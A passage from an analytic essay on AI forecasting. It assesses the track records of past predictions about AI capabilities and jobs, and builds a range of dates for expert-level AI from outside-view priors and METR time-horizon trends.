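That finding resulted from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant relying on expert intuition, either the person's own or someone else's. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

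When Armstrong then sorted the predictors correctly, the groups did differ. Of the predictions by AGI researchers, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Grace's organisation also removed duplicates and survey results from the data, which left 65 predictions. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median predicted year in predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Either the AGI researchers know something that the others don't, or optimists are more likely to go into AGI research. The data can't show which explanation is right, and the two groups, with 13 and 16 people, are too small to support firm conclusions.

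The cleaned data do point to a bias in who predicts in public. People who volunteer a public prediction name dates around a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys, although the comparison is rough. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the 95 predictions in the collection come from only three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collection is therefore a much smaller sample of opinion than 95 independent predictions would be.

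### "They were wrong before"

By 2012, only 15 of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected had failed. The others had not come due, and about half of the 95 are still open because the median predicted date is 2030. This record therefore gives limited support to the common argument that any forecast of AI arriving soon will fail because earlier ones did.

The predictions that had come due were also bound to be wrong. Suppose that in 1970 a hundred people had predicted dates spread evenly from 1980 to 2090, and that AI will in fact arrive in 2035, the middle of that range. As a group, these people are unbiased. Yet by the end of 2026, about 42 of them have been proved wrong, all because their dates were too early, and none has been proved right. Anyone checking the record in 2026 would conclude that people are always too optimistic about AI, because those who were too pessimistic can't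 be proved wrong until AI arrives.

For the same reason, the past success of "not yet" proves little, because that answer is right every year until the event happens, whether that is next year or next century. Sceptics of chess computers were right for forty years after Simon's talk. A long wait does suggest that the chance in any one year is not very high, and some outside-view estimates of dates start from that. But Simon's failed prediction is mostly evidence about the years up to 1985.

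A better version of the argument is that if today's forecasters are optimistic in the way Simon was, their dates should be moved back. The gap of around a decade gives some reason to do that for people who volunteer predictions in public, but the evidence is weaker for experts in general. Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which had asked when AI would manage 32 specific tasks. The researchers' answers implied that about nine would be feasible by early 2023, and Levermore judged that ten were. Their Brier score would have been worse if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, or closer by the same factor. Their score of 0.21 is not impressive, since someone who somehow knew to say 31% for every task would have done about as well. They were about right on the overall pace but not very good at predicting which tasks would come first.

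Some of the experts' longer forecasts now look much too late. Their median forecast for AI proving and generating top mathematical theorems was a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to illustrate how hard it is to predict a breakthrough that needs new ideas rather than just more work. It had been open since 1859, which they took as a hint that a proof wasn't close. In November 2026 AI helped to prove it. This shows that a problem can go unsolved for more than 150 years and then be solved long before most experts expect, though one surprise at roughly the experts' 10% date doesn't show that they were badly calibrated.

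The old predictions do support Armstrong and Sotala's own advice to be far less certain of any date. For someone who holds the narrow forecast from the illustrative example, that means moving towards the broad one, which gives higher chances of both early and late arrival. Shifting the same nine-year range to the 2060s would repeat Good's mistake with a later date.

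## Checking how recent forecasts about AI have fared

Since about 2021, forecasters have answered much more precise questions about AI than Simon or Good did. Organisers name a test and a date in advance, and forecasters give probabilities. Enough of those dates have passed to show which way the forecasts have been wrong, but the results cover only a few years and are mostly about what AI can do.

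### Four AI results that forecasters thought unlikely

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They spent much of their time on catastrophes that might happen by 2100, and on trying to change one another's minds, but many of the 172 questions were about nearer events. By 2025, 38 of them had answers, and the institute summarised the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

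Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the chance each group assigned to the result that AI systems later achieved.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
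| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school students. A year later, several solved every problem, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters made the less accurate forecasts on all four tests.

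The experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters because they are more hopeful about whatever technology they work on, rather than because they understood AI better. In the same tournament, climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts about green technology less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. On questions within the experts' own fields, the two groups' overall accuracy was almost identical.

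Individual participants, whether superforecasters or experts, also failed to beat either of two very simple methods, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation (roughly the distance from an average participant to one in the top sixth), which was perhaps enough to beat predicting no change but not enough to beat extending the trend. Participants did far better than a sample of the educated public, so they had some skill. The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The result covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that extending a trend would have worked for the four AI tests. It does mean that anyone whose forecast departs from a trend should be able to explain why.

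In an earlier experiment, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. Here too, both AI researchers and superforecasters underestimated AI's scores on tests such as MATH. Sarma and colleagues report that the researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating the scores. People who work on AI may learn faster from surprises about it, but two years of results from one project are limited evidence.

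### Accurate forecasters don't agree about the long run

The tournament's most important result for anyone forecasting 2040 or 2050 is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, whether from AI or anything else. The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, and the most accurate group was not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate.

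People look at track records mainly to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe. In this tournament, the best short-range forecasters didn't lean one way or the other about 2100. The scores therefore don't support the claim that the best forecasters expect AI to change little this century, or the claim that the forecasters who saw AI progress coming are the ones who are worried.

The first argument is common because superforecasters tend to expect slower AI progress than experts do. The second became tempting in 2025, when the superforecasters' low forecasts for the Olympiad came out. Both rely on treating a group's average forecast as the forecast of its most accurate members.

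The test was not very sensitive, because thirty-eight questions are few for measuring one person's skill. Most of the questions were not about AI, and the long-range ones were about disasters rather than jobs.

The next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Others cover the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries and the share of the US economy made up of software and information services. These will be some of the first forecasts from the tournament to bear on anything like Question B, about the amount of paid cognitive work.

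### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that asks the same people new questions every few weeks or months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the second round of answers, from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people working in the industry and staff of policy think tanks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to the uncertainty each expert expressed. Most of the forecasts were far more cautious than AI company heads' warnings that superintelligence was close.

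Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared some of the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. The table gives the main cases from his comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| | Whose forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (extremely hard maths problems) | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
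| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

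Todd's two test forecasts were too low, and most people's were even lower. He had also forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI nearly reached that level more than three years early. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. When they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked well.

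Company heads look much worse on the website AI Forecast Ledger, which grades prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of the eleven in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The only hit was the prediction of the Olympiad gold medal. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The Ledger's verdict differs from Todd's partly because it counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near miss. The Ledger also picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Its scoring may be more useful to a manager deciding whether to hire this year, but an error of eight months hardly matters to someone estimating a date in the 2030s.

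Todd gives two reasons for his own errors that would apply to a lot of other people. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, so he often chose a number halfway between, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve that test scores follow. At the low end, steady progress tends to multiply a score rather than add to it, so after a rise from 2% to 4%, the next scores would be nearer to 8%, 16% and 32%. It is easy to add two points each time instead, which gives a forecast of 10% when the real score is 32%.

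His comparison is informal, and he chose what to include. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the results favor his own view. He does report one forecast that may turn out too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' yearly revenue rate by the end of 2026. OpenAI's revenue was also running about $20 billion below the company's earlier projections in October 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

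The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, noticed that one question about slow, moderate and rapid progress asked what the panel would later judge to have happened, but the published results presented the answers as the chance of each scenario. Respondents had probably misread the question too. The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and said the main findings still stood. The problem doesn't affect questions about test scores.

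### Mathematics, and some forecasts that were about right

The largest known miss is in mathematics. For *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 when AI would solve a long-unsolved problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a million-dollar award for each of seven famous problems, and the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Fewer than 1,580 people probably answered the question, because AI Impacts puts most of its questions to a random fraction of respondents, but the miss is too large for that to matter.

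Later forecasts were not much closer. In August and September 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd himself had said 7% by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict fast progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

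The LEAP experts' forecast of 10% is harder to call a mistake than the researchers' forecast of 2054, which gave even odds of a wait of about thirty years or more. Still, both groups saw AI doing well on problems with known answers and thought new discoveries were much further off. Todd says he expected a larger gap between solving such problems and making new discoveries than there was.

Some forecasts for 2025 did well, with modest errors in both directions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median survey respondent expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right for a test of AI research engineering and slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified, where AI has to fix faults in real software. It was too low for simple computer-use tasks (60% against an actual 72.6%) and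 for hacking challenges (62% against 82%). The respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026. They may follow AI unusually closely, since they chose to fill in a survey about it.

A prediction by Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster, shows how hard it can be to tell when a forecast has failed. In January 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning it completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the figure would be between 15 and 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November the evaluator METR put the best public models at up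 to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had moved to a new and harder set of tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Cotra's original forecast doesn't look bad.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 tasks, the same ones that Levermore scored, and called their overall sense of the pace "just right". So the forecasts that expected progress to be too slow are mainly those made since about 2021, when progress sped up. If progress slowed, forecasts could start to err in the other direction.

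### Few questions, and not a fair sample

The scores so far probably overstate how often forecasters expected milestones too late, because a question about when something will happen can be settled early only if it happens early. Suppose forecasters give each of twenty milestones even odds of arriving by 2030, and they are right on average, so ten arrive before then and ten after. If four have arrived by the end of 2026, only those four can be scored, and the forecasters will have expected all four too late. Scores for old predictions of human-level AI were biased in the opposite direction.

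Questions about the level of something on a fixed date don't have this problem, because they can be scored on that date whether progress is fast or slow. The MATH, MMLU and QuALITY questions were of this kind, as were those in the 2025 survey. These questions deserve the most weight, and forecasts on them still tended to underestimate progress, though less dramatically than the forecasts about the Olympiad or the Millennium problem did.

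The questions also depend on one another. When predicting test scores, a well-calibrated forecaster should see a score so high that they gave it, or anything higher, less than a 10% chance about one time in ten. If the tournament's four AI questions were unrelated, well-calibrated people would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% only about once in a thousand tries, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. (This is rough, because the figures are group averages.) But the four results share a cause, since language models improved faster than people expected, and two of the four are maths tests. If that cause explained everything, there was only one surprise, of a size that well-calibrated superforecasters should meet about one time in ten and experts one time in four. The true figures lie somewhere between these, so the evidence that superforecasters were miscalibrated about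 AI is fairly good but much weaker than four separate failures would be.

Organisers choose to test things that have a clear score, and AI companies work hard to raise those scores, but much of what an office worker does has no score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares projections from benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's work inside the two companies. For the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based projections are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam says the gap has been growing. The exact ratios mean little, because the companies' own tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing. But a gap of that size matters for Question A, which requires AI to match top experts on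 real projects. Forecasters could underestimate AI's progress on FrontierMath and still be right about its progress on real projects, or even overestimate it.

### Hinton, and a shortage of radiologists

Panels have asked much less about particular jobs, so most of the forecasts on record are well-known remarks by individuals. The most famous is about radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better", but added that it might be ten.

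Hinton's five years ended in 2021 and his ten in late 2026. AI Forecast Ledger lists the prediction under the heading "Radiologists obsolete", scores it against 2021, and marks it as missed. The prediction itself was that AI would do better than radiologists, which is a claim about capability. His advice to stop training radiologists turned it into a forecast about jobs, because the advice made sense only if hospitals were going to need fewer of them.

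American hospitals needed more radiologists in 2025. They offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*, and average pay for radiologists had risen by about 48% since 2015. Hospitals had bought plenty of AI tools, but many handled only one kind of finding and did worse on scans from hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Radiologists also spend most of their time on things other than reading scans, such as talking to patients and other doctors. Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his forecast had been only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

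Hinton's 2016 advice was bad for the people it was aimed at, though he may turn out to be right about the direction of change. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a student who ignored the advice would have qualified around when Hinton's first deadline passed, and found hospitals short of radiologists.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

*The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, put 47% of US employment in a high-risk group of occupations that were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". That tentative period would end between 2023 and 2033. Newspapers have often quoted the pair as predicting that machines would take nearly half of American jobs, but the 47% was not a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many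 jobs will actually be automated".

To get the figure, they and a group of machine learning researchers first judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using official descriptions of how much each occupation depends on skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. Any occupation that scored above 70% counted as high risk. This put everyone in an occupation in the same group, although people with the same job title often do different tasks. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at individual workers' tasks instead and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

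Most people have read the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and so far it looks far too high. American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013. The figure is harder to score as a forecast of what machines could do, because nobody has tested AI on whole occupations in the way Question A would require. The model's ranking of jobs has held up poorly, though. It gave accountants a 94% chance of being automatable and software application developers about 4%, but writing software has since become one of the things AI does best.

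### Amodei on code and on entry-level jobs

People still argue about two forecasts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. The first forecast was due between June and September 2025, and the second by March 2026.

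Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed, but Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. Both can be right, because he hadn't said whose code he meant. The forecast was clearly too early for all code written anywhere, but about right or slightly early for code at the most advanced AI companies.

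Either way, the forecast was not about programmers' jobs. Amodei said in the same talk that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how it should fit together. In one study, AI produced code faster than people could review it, and the extra code did not lead to more finished programs, according to an October 2026 Ars Technica report quoted in *The Wire*. A company in that position might need fewer people to write code and more to check it.

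The second forecast, about jobs, came from Amodei, who told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. Because he said "could", no outcome would strictly prove him wrong, so his statement is more a warning than a forecast. To score it, someone would have to ask him for a probability.

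Nothing on that scale has happened yet. Unemployment in the United States was still below 5% at the end of 2025, and Todd found no large effect of AI on employment or economic output as of October 2026. But in their 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. AI may not explain all of that fall, because higher interest rates and a slump in hiring at technology companies began at about the same time. The fall is also much smaller than the half in Amodei's forecast, though it affected the group he named. His forecast remains open, with more than three years left in its window, but unemployment looks unlikely to reach the top of his range in the early part of that window.

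*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that over half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of the work they do now, compared with 5% of American workers in general. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and both groups can check them against their own jobs in 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment.

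### Where the two records differ

On the evidence so far, AI's capabilities have mostly advanced faster than forecast, while well-known forecasts about jobs have either predicted change too soon or can't be judged yet. Some of that difference comes from who was forecasting. The capability forecasts that have been scored came from panels of tens or hundreds of people, while the job forecasts came from a few individuals whose remarks became famous because they were startling. Panels didn't predict economic change too soon. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or output by now.

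The contrast partly holds within a single group of forecasters. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which participants underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also somewhat overestimated economic measures. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. More recently, however, the use of AI at work and AI companies' revenue have both risen faster than most of Todd's fellow forecasters expected. Of RAND's three stages, capability and deployment have both exceeded recent forecasts, while transformation of the labour market has hardly begun.

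Hinton's mistake suggests one reason. He predicted that hospitals would need fewer radiologists because AI would read scans better, but he didn't separately estimate the need for radiologists, which also depended on the rest of the job, the reliability of the tools and the demand for scans. A forecaster who had learned from the tournament to expect faster AI progress could repeat the mistake by making the dates for both questions earlier. The recent record gives some reason to choose an earlier date for Question A if the original date came from people like the panel's experts or superforecasters. It gives much less reason to change a date for Question B, because there has so far been no large fall in paid work that forecasters could have underestimated.

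Even the case for changing a forecast on Question A is weaker for people who have already updated. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar change of mind about AI's ability to forecast, which is also cognitive work. In 2025 he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought it was close, after the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test. Someone who has already moved a predicted date earlier because of news like this shouldn't move it again on learning that forecasters in 2022 expected progress to be slower than it was.

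## Turning the evidence into a range of dates

Track records give a forecaster some idea of which way to lean, but not a date. To get a range of dates for Question A, about AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive work, a forecaster can ask how long comparable achievements took, extend a trend in what AI can do, and then allow for the chance that either calculation is badly wrong. The two calculations give answers decades apart, so the range depends heavily on how much weight the forecaster gives each one.

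### How long such things usually take

The simplest outside view uses one fact: researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and haven't done it. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the odds for the bent coin, can turn that into a probability if each year counts as a toss and success counts as heads. By the end of 2026 there have been about 70 tosses and no heads, so the chance of success in the next year is (0 + 1) / (70 + 2), or 1 in 72. The chance of failure is 71/72 in the next year, 72/73 in the year after, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together almost everything cancels, and the chance of success within m years comes out as

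m / (71 + m).

That is 12% for ten years, and it doesn't reach 50% until 2097.

Davidson (2021) made the same calculation for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* and pointed out its flaws. In 1956 the rule would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about AI is different.

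Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/F, instead of accepting Laplace's one half. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 / (F + n/v),

where v sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting guess. Suppose the guess is 1/100 and a hundred years of failure follow. If v is 10, the chance falls only to 1/110. If v is 0.1, it collapses to 1/1,100. Davidson finds both reactions unreasonable and prefers a v between a half and 1. When v is 1, the chance of success within m years is m / (F + n − 1 + m), and setting F to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

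The choice of F depends on what the forecaster compares AI with. Davidson listed 11 major goals that scientific fields had reached, in a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the fields that failed, he thought a cautious reader might give such a goal a 25% chance of being reached in its first century, and an optimist 50% in its first fifty years. The forecaster could also compare AI with famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had been settling about 1 in 170 each year. The table applies the formula from the end of 2026, with v set to 1.

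| Comparison class | Chance in the first year | By end of 2036 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 12% | 25% |
| Goals of a serious scientific field, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 8% | 17% |
| Technologies that transform work and society (upper limit) | 1/130 | 5% | 11% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4% | 9% |
| Goals of a serious scientific field, cautious reading | 1/300 | 3% | 6% |

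The chance of success within ten years varies almost threefold between comparison classes that all sound sensible. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the class least like building AI, and the data come from before AI began solving conjectures.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a toss. In 2021 Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 4% if each toss was a calendar year, 8% if it was a year of work by one researcher, and 15% if it was an increase in computing power. The last two were higher because research work and computing power were both growing fast, so the next fifteen years would contain many tosses. A weighted average of these versions was 8%, and other choices Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

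All of these figures leave out how good AI is now. They suit someone who knows only how much effort went into AI each year since 1956 and whether it had succeeded yet. Davidson doesn't rely on them alone. In *Updates from METR report* (November 2026), he reported a strong shift towards earlier dates because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised.

The outside view is still useful at the late end of a range. Large scientific goals often take several decades longer than the people pursuing them expect, and anyone who gives almost no chance to dates after 2050 has to explain why this goal won't. The outside view also shows that seventy years of failure can't by themselves justify a chance as low as 1% by 2036. To get that low, a forecaster needs to have believed before anyone started that the work would probably take about a thousand years.

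### Extending the time-horizon trend

For an inside view, most forecasters now start from the trend in time horizons. To measure an AI system's time horizon, METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to the system's successes and failures on the same tasks. The horizon is the task length, measured by how long the professionals take, at which the system succeeds half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours, and that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

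A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 22 months and gives a date of autumn 2028. The pace could also slow towards its earlier rate. METR (2026) measured a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record, compared with 131 days since 2023. At seven months per doubling, slightly slower than the long-run average, the 6.2 doublings would take 43 months, until mid-2030.

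| Target horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Months, if doubling takes 3.6 | Months, if doubling takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two working weeks) | 1.6 | 6 | 11 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 7.8 | 28 | 55 |

METR's original extrapolation in 2025 had put the working month in 2030. From the November figures it comes in 2027 or 2028.

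The measurements are rough, but because the horizon doubles every few months, even a large error in its present level would move the date only slightly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. These results make the extrapolation look very precise, but there are serious doubts about whether the horizon measures what Question A asks for and whether the trend will last.

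The 50% success rate is an average across tasks that AI handles with very different reliability. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks fall into which group has to check everything. METR (2026) notes that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98%, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, which nobody has. If, for illustration, the horizon at the reliability an employer needs is a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, that adds 3.3 doublings, or a year at the fast pace and nearly two at the slow one.

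The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions, results that a computer can score, and no need to know a particular company or client. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for software. If those shorter horizons grew at the same rate as software's, they would trail by about 19 to 24 months at the fast pace and by three to four years at the slow one. Naam found a gap of similar size between benchmark projections and AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. A constant gap would only delay the date, but Naam thinks this one is growing, which would mean that real work is on a slower trend.

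There is some reason to expect that. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train AI more easily because computers can check the answers automatically. METR's November tests included some work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Question A requires AI to match experts at virtually all cognitive work, so the date will depend largely on the kinds of work where AI improves most slowly.

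Nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough, either. Cotra points out that a project lasting months usually breaks down into smaller pieces, so AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might handle much longer projects by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because the people on a project need some grasp of the whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project set a required horizon for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In spring 2026 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut the requirement from three years to one year at 80% success because a single new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August the team was looking for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it a huge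 weakness that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

The dates in the table also assume a constant doubling time. They are too late if each doubling comes faster than the one before, and too early if training on checkable tasks stops producing gains. METR notes that changing only the setting for how quickly doublings speed up in the AI Futures Project's model can move its forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the trend's past speed may therefore have come from this easier range. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling in the data was about equally hard, but the data include no tasks close to 2,000 hours long.

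The calculation doesn't include adoption. That doesn't matter for Question A, but a forecast for Question B, which is about hours of paid work, needs a separate estimate of adoption.

### Allowing for the model being wrong

The trend gives 2028 or 2030, while the outside view gives a chance of less than 15% by 2036. It is better for a forecaster to write down two or more accounts that might be right, turn each into a forecast distribution, and give each a probability. Picking one account, or naming a year in between, throws away information.

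The example below gives equal weight to two accounts. The medians, spreads and weights are illustrative, though there are reasons for the medians. In the fast account, the time-horizon trend is a good guide to cognitive work in general. The median for this account is three years from December 2026, a little later than the fast extrapolation, to allow for reliability and messier tasks. In the slow account, the trend mostly reflects work that computers can check, and matching experts at other work needs advances nobody has made yet. The median here is twenty years, much earlier than Laplace's rule gives, because even a sceptic has more evidence about AI than the fact that nobody has succeeded yet.

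Both distributions are lognormal, the curve with a long late tail used for the narrow and broad forecasts. A lognormal is defined by its median and its log-spread, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time. The fast account has a log-spread of 0.9, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the wait is within a factor of about 2.5 (e^0.9) of the median, or between 1.2 and 7.4 years. The slow account has a log-spread of 1.0, so the corresponding range is 7.4 to 54 years.

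To combine the fast and slow accounts, the forecaster averages their probabilities at each date. The fast account gives an 84% chance that AI will arrive within 7.4 years, and the slow one gives 16%. The average is 50%, so 7.4 years is the median of the combined forecast.

| | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast account alone | 0.9 years | 3 years | 9.5 years | 50% | 91% |
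| Slow account alone | 5.6 years | 20 years | 72 years | 3% | 24% |
| Equal mixture | 1.4 years | 7.4 years | 47 years | 26% | 58% |

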